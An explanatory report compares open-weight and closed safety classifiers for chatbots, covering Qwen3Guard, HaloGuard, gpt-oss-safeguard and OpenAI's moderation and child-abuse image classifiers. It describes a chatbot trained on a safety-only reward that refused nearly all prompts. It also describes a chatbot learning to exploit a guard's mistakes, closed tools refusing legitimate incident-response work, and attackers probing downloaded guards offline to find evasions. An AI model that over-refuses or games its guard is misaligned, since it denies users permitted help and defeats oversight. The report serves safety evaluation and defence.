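A hospital or law firm that doesn't want to send its chatbot's answers to another company for checking can run an open-weight classifier on its own hardware. Mistral AI says that Shieldstral runs on a single graphics chip with 16 GB of memory, which is plausible because its 3 billion parameters take about 6 GB at the usual two bytes each.

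*Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j* (Eisele, 2026) shows Java programmers how to run Shieldstral locally, use it to check a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and test thresholds for their own policies. The tutorial is evidence that one developer can do this with ordinary tools, but not that many companies do.

The obvious alternative to a downloaded guard is OpenAI's moderation model, which takes text and images and returns a flag and a score for each category. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), it is free up to a rate limit. But users have to send their text to OpenAI and can't retrain the model. They also depend on OpenAI to document the model and keep it running. OpenAI's document is from June 2026, about 20 months after the date in the model's name. Every product that relies on Perspective API, another hosted service, must find a replacement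 by the end of 2026, whereas a downloaded guard keeps working after its developer stops supporting it.

NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* reports that closed AI tools refused to help investigate a break-in at Hugging Face because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open general-purpose model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion. GLM 5.2 isn't a guard, so this is only indirect evidence about open guards, but it shows how a false alarm can obstruct legitimate work when the user can't adjust the system that raised it.

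#### Outside testing

The benefit of open release with the best evidence is that outsiders can check the guards. Outsiders found that Llama Guard 3 tends to judge a response by its prompt, and they measured a score for Qwen3Guard-8B on XSTest ten points below the Qwen team's own. Harsh and colleagues' comparison of 14 guards had serious flaws, but readers could identify them and run a better comparison.

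By contrast, the refusal rates and attack results for Anthropic's classifiers come from Anthropic. The company paid outsiders to attack the system, which is a demanding test. But a bug bounty is meant to find harmful content the classifiers miss, and an outsider can't easily use one to measure how often they block harmless answers.

#### Adapting a guard

Developers can retrain somebody else's guard, but this has not always improved it much. Astroware AI, which later made the HaloGuards, began by retraining Qwen3Guard-4B on its private data to make a guard that reads only prompts. *Halo4B-guard-alpha* reports that average F1 rose from 85.8% to 86.5%, a gain not much larger than the difference between two training runs in NVIDIA's reasoning experiment. For HaloGuard 2.0, the company started from Qwen3.5-0.8B, an ordinary open language model, so the open base model was probably more useful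 to it than the open guard.

Open data has helped more with language coverage. Lenin and colleagues used 1,055,192 labelled responses from the open dataset PolyGuardMix to make a version of HaloGuard 2.0 for 17 languages. Without it, a small company would have had to translate and label a million responses itself.

Public data alone wasn't enough for the multilingual guard. It scored well below the much larger PolyGuard-Qwen when trained only on PolyGuardMix. The developers' own corrective examples then cut its misses from 1,531 to 360 and its false alarms from 1,999 to 1,482. PolyGuardMix also labels only whole responses, so the guard learned to treat every unsafe response as harmful from its first word. This is a handicap because the guard is meant to detect when harm begins.

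Open release gives outside researchers access to a guard model's internal features. NExT-Guard uses Qwen3Guard's features to judge a response token by token, which nobody outside Alibaba could have done with only the model's verdicts.

Adapting a guard also takes knowledge that small teams often lack. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), an American non-profit, runs a community where developers share open safety models and their experience with them. In October 2026 it added PolicyLM, a guard with 1.7 billion parameters from the company Musubi that takes the user's policy as input and scores several categories at once. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) announced a free guide that compares models on accuracy under a company's own policy, cost at its volume of traffic, speed, and how easily they adapt to a changed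 policy. It also invited people to a workshop to run one of their own policies through several of the community's models and see where the results differ. This test is a better basis for choosing a guard than an average F1, and it requires models that anyone can run.

#### Training a safer chatbot

Developers can also use a guard's verdicts as a reward when training a chatbot, but the result depends heavily on how they design the reward. When the Qwen team rewarded Qwen3-4B, a small chatbot, only for safety, it refused almost everything.

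The team had the chatbot answer each harmful prompt eight times and discarded prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, because identical results provide no basis for preferring one answer over another. This left about 6,700 examples for the version that answers without "thinking" first. The team then compared two rewards.

The safety-only reward was 1 if Qwen3Guard-4B labelled the response safe and 0 otherwise. The mixed reward also used a second model that scores helpfulness:

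- An unsafe response earned its helpfulness score or −10, whichever was lower.
- A refusal earned its helpfulness score or −5, whichever was lower.
- Any other response earned its helpfulness score.

Suppose a detailed harmful answer has a helpfulness score of 4 and a dull but safe answer has a score of 1. The harmful answer earns −10, a refusal earns −5, and the dull answer earns 1. Refusing is better than giving a harmful answer, but a safe, somewhat helpful answer is better than either.

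The table shows results with thinking turned off. Qwen3-235B judged safety, and WildGuard detected refusals. The last column is the chatbot's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of answer quality.

| Training | Safe responses | Refusals | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Safety-only reward | 99.7% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Mixed reward | 86.5% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

The safety-only reward produced a nearly useless chatbot. The test had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, so if the refusal rate covers all of them, the chatbot must have refused at least 135 of the harmless prompts. With the mixed reward, the chatbot was much safer than before and refused less often.

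With the mixed reward, the stricter judge still classified 13.5% of responses as unsafe. In the version with thinking, the share of safe responses rose from 43.8% to 83.4%, but the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 55.9% to 51.2%. The Qwen team describes the trained model as retaining high general capability, which is generous given the lower GPQA score.

Training against a guard can also teach a chatbot to exploit the guard's mistakes. If Qwen3Guard wrongly passes some kind of harmful answer, the reward encourages more of them. For this reason, the Qwen team used other models to judge the results. A company that trains its chatbot with one guard should probably put a different guard on its output, since the first will be worst at catching the harmful answers the chatbot has learned to get past it.

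### What could go wrong

#### Studying the guard in private

An attacker with a copy of a guard can test texts against it as often as they like, without a provider seeing the attempts or closing their account. The attacker may also get an exact score for each text, whereas a live product would only show whether the text was blocked.

Speed matters here. Anthropic counted 695,000 attempts against its older pair of classifiers. In Stepanov and Smechov's test, Qwen3Guard-8B processed 65 texts a second, a rate at which 695,000 texts would take about three hours. Even if long, realistic texts took several times as long, the cost would be small.

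Developers have observed weaknesses that such a search could find. Lenin and colleagues disclose that an earlier model in the HaloGuard 2.0 line could miss harm that followed certain kinds of harmless text, and they describe how they changed the training and scoring in response. The argument that attackers could use a weakness found offline to get real help with something dangerous from a live product is hypothetical.

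Evading an output guard is harder than evading an input guard. An attacker writes the prompt but not the response, so they need to get the chatbot to comply and to word its response in a way that the guard misses. They also may not know which guard the product uses.

As defenders of open release point out, people can probe closed guards too. Attackers found more than a dozen serious weaknesses in the older pair of Anthropic's classifiers. But they had to go through Anthropic's service, where the company could watch them and learn from what they did, so secrecy probably still makes attacks slower and easier to notice.

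A deployer can start from a public guard and make a private version by retraining the weights, writing its own policy, or adding a second guard that it doesn't name. An attacker who practises on the public version then has only an approximate copy of the target. How much this helps depends on how many of the original weaknesses survive the retraining. A light retraining like Astroware's may leave most of them in place, so a deployer should test the private version against the public version's known failures.

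#### Using the guard for something else

Someone could use a guard's scores to find the most harmful passages in a large collection, or reverse the reward in the Qwen experiment to train a more harmful chatbot. These risks are inferred from how scores work, rather than demonstrated. The extra danger seems modest, because people who want a harmful chatbot can already download uncensored ones. Guard developers themselves use such models to write training data.

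Censorship is a more realistic worry. A government or company could use a guard to filter what a chatbot says about its critics, and guards with political rules already exist. CHILLGuard's policy begins with violations of "Core Socialist Values". Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive topics, which its written policy limits to demonstrably false claims that could deceive the public or harm society. The unpublished political test would help settle whether Qwen3Guard keeps to that limit.

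Policy-adaptive guards are easier to misuse because they don't need labelled examples. A ministry could give gpt-oss-safeguard a policy for finding posts about a protest, and the model's Apache 2.0 licence doesn't forbid this. But a determined government could train its own classifier, so open release mostly helps those with less money or skill.

#### Spreading harmful training data

Guards need harmful examples to learn from, and publishing those examples makes them available to everyone. Several later guards, for example, were trained on text from the WildGuardMix dataset.

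Much of the harmful text in released training data probably hasn't helped anyone do harm, because it came from fairly weak chatbots that anyone could run. Releasing detailed writing about weapons would be a more serious risk, and publishing images of child abuse would be a crime in most countries. Developers can avoid most of the problem by releasing a classifier's weights without its training data, but then outsiders can't check the labels.

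#### No way to take it back

Anthropic could replace its two guards with a better system for the traffic it handles, but the developer of a downloaded guard can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. Old copies keep their faults, and the developer may not know who is running them.

Developers cannot recall or fix copies of a classifier that others have already downloaded, although how much harm this does is uncertain. It also means that users can keep running their copies if a hosted service closes. A deployer can limit the harm by recording which version it runs and repeating its tests when the developer reports a fault.

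NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* (August 2026) describes a draft scheme in which organisations would confidentially report AI incidents and near misses, warn the people affected and publish advice on recurring failures. The scheme is meant for AI agents and cybersecurity in general, but it seems to fit a shared weakness in a popular guard too, and might help a little with that problem.

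#### The industry's case for openness

The Open Secure AI Alliance is drafting those guidelines. NVIDIA and other companies formed the alliance to share open tools for defence, and by August 2026 it had more than 120 members, including Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Mistral released Shieldstral the same day the guidelines came out, and NVIDIA lists it among the members' contributions.

In its founding statement, the alliance concedes that people can misuse open models or weaken their safeguards. But it argues that closed systems carry the same risks, and that keeping weights closed "does not prevent determined attackers" from seeking or exploiting powerful AI. It asks governments to treat open security tools as defensive assets and to avoid blanket restrictions.

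The reply is correct but incomplete, because a safeguard can be worth having even if it doesn't stop the most determined attackers. The relevant comparison is between how much an open guard helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, and the statement has no figures on either. NVIDIA also isn't a neutral party, because it sells the chips on which many companies would run open models. The argument for open release seems strongest for ordinary guards, because a small company would otherwise probably use a worse guard or none. It is weaker when one missed response could help someone make a weapon.

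### Different releases for different tools

The four classifiers below represent most of the range between secret and public.

| Classifier | Who can use it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers | Anthropic, to protect Claude | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's child-abuse image classifier | Approved organisations, through OpenAI's service | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's moderation model | Anyone, through OpenAI's service, up to a rate limit | OpenAI |
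| gpt-oss-safeguard | Anyone, on their own machines | Anyone, for their own copy |

Anthropic's decision not to release its classifiers is easy to defend. They screen for content about weapons that could kill many people, and the newest system relies on a probe that reads Claude's internal activations. Nobody without access to those activations could use the probe, so publishing it would bring few of the usual benefits. Anthropic did publish the method, so developers of open models can build their own version.

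#### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI prepared this release with ROOST over several months. ROOST helped find out what developers needed, tested the model and worked on the documentation. Discord, SafetyKit and Tomoro also took part in early testing. Vinay Rao, ROOST's chief technology officer, said the model was skilful at understanding different policies. His opinion is useful because he had tried the model, but ROOST was also a partner in the launch.

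OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* recommends using the models only to classify content, but notes that anyone who downloads an open model can talk to it directly. OpenAI therefore ran its chatbot safety tests on the guard as well. This precaution makes sense for any guard built from a complete language model, which may still be able to write the content it is supposed to detect. It matters much less for a small encoder such as GLiGuard, which can't generate text.

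OpenAI's published guard performs almost as well as Safety Reasoner, the internal tool it did not release. The published guard did slightly better on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, though the difference wasn't statistically significant, and marginally worse on ToxicChat. Safety Reasoner had a clearer lead only when the models had to apply several policies at once. The release therefore gave the public most of the capability, though OpenAI still has a somewhat better version whose weaknesses are harder for outsiders to study.

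### OpenAI's child-abuse image classifier

In *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 16, 2026), OpenAI announced a classifier that estimates whether an image is child sexual abuse material. It isn't an output guard for text, but services that generate images can use it to check what their models produce. It also has a separate signal for whether the material may be AI-generated.

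The usual method for finding such images compares each upload with digital fingerprints of known material. It can't detect new images, whether photographed or AI-generated, so platforms also need classifiers.

#### Who can get it

The classifier is free, but only for organisations that apply and are approved. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), an applicant needs a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American non-profit that receives such reports.

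A small company might not have either. ROOST offers a free program called Coop, which companies run on their own machines to manage review queues, decision records, appeals and reports to NCMEC. OpenAI connected the classifier to Coop at launch, so the release is mixed, with a closed classifier inside freely available software.

Vetting has clear advantages for this subject. With open weights, an offender could check images against the classifier before uploading them, or use it to find more. OpenAI can also withdraw access from an organisation that misuses the service, which would be impossible if the organisation had downloaded the weights.

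#### How often is a flag right?

With the classifier, OpenAI (2026) published a model card that describes how the model works, how the company tested it and where it is weak. ROOST singles out the section that explains why precision can be very different on real traffic, where abusive images are far rarer than in a prepared test set.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the main results from OpenAI and its early partners:

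| Tester | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Number of images flagged, compared with its existing tool | 48% fewer |
| fal | High-confidence flags that reviewers confirmed as new abuse material | 72% |
| invideo AI | Flagged cases that led to a ban | About 25% |
| SafetyKit | Drawings and animations sexualising children that the classifier detected | 90% |

OpenAI estimates that the new classifier finds roughly the same number of abusive images as the old one while flagging 52% as many images. If so, each flag is 1/0.52, or about 1.9, times as likely to be right, consistent with the company's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. Reviewers would have about half as many images to look at, which is valuable because the work is distressing. The ratio alone doesn't give the precision, which could have risen from 10% to 19% or from 40% to 77%.

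The partners' figures are closer to what a deployer needs, but they measure different things. The 72% covers only high-confidence flags, and some of the other 28% may have been abuse material that was already known. A ban is a decision about a user, and a company might have reasons not to ban someone even when a flag is correct. The 90% measures recall, so a deployer can't use it to work out how many flags are false. An organisation that joins the programme is likely to see precision that differs from all of these figures.

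#### What outside experts thought

Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, say that the model card gives users of a child-safety classifier, for the first time, the information they need to use it as effectively as possible. ROOST calls the card the first for any classifier of this kind.

Rodriguez and colleagues praised the openness, but the results worried them. The main signal detected about 61.3% of abusive images in which the child was tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The miss rate for images of Black children was therefore about 2.5 to 4 times as high. If the test set resembles real cases, abuse of Black children is much more likely to go unnoticed. Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the cause and demonstrate an improvement. ROOST adds that the classifier is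 weaker on images of the youngest children, and that OpenAI hasn't yet tested it on video.

A single average would have hidden this gap, and nobody can tell whether rival classifiers have it too, because their makers don't publish such figures. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains why even basic documentation matters. Some classifiers are trained on real abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. The second kind can miss images where the child's face isn't visible, and a platform that doesn't know which kind it has bought won't know to check for this.

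These experts are not entirely independent. Camille François, one of the five who wrote the assessment, works at ROOST, OpenAI's partner in the launch, and three of the five had earlier called for model cards like this one. Their criticism of the racial gap makes the assessment more credible, but they were judging OpenAI's numbers and had not tested the classifier themselves.

In this respect the closed classifier is better documented than many open guards, whose developers report an average F1 but little about whom the errors affect. Documentation doesn't replace an outside check, however. In the model card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST has started research on the accuracy of these tools under Rebecca Portnoff, its first scientific fellow. Approved organisations can already measure precision by reviewing what the classifier flags. Measuring what it misses is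 much harder, because someone legally allowed to handle the material has to collect and label a test set that represents all the children concerned.
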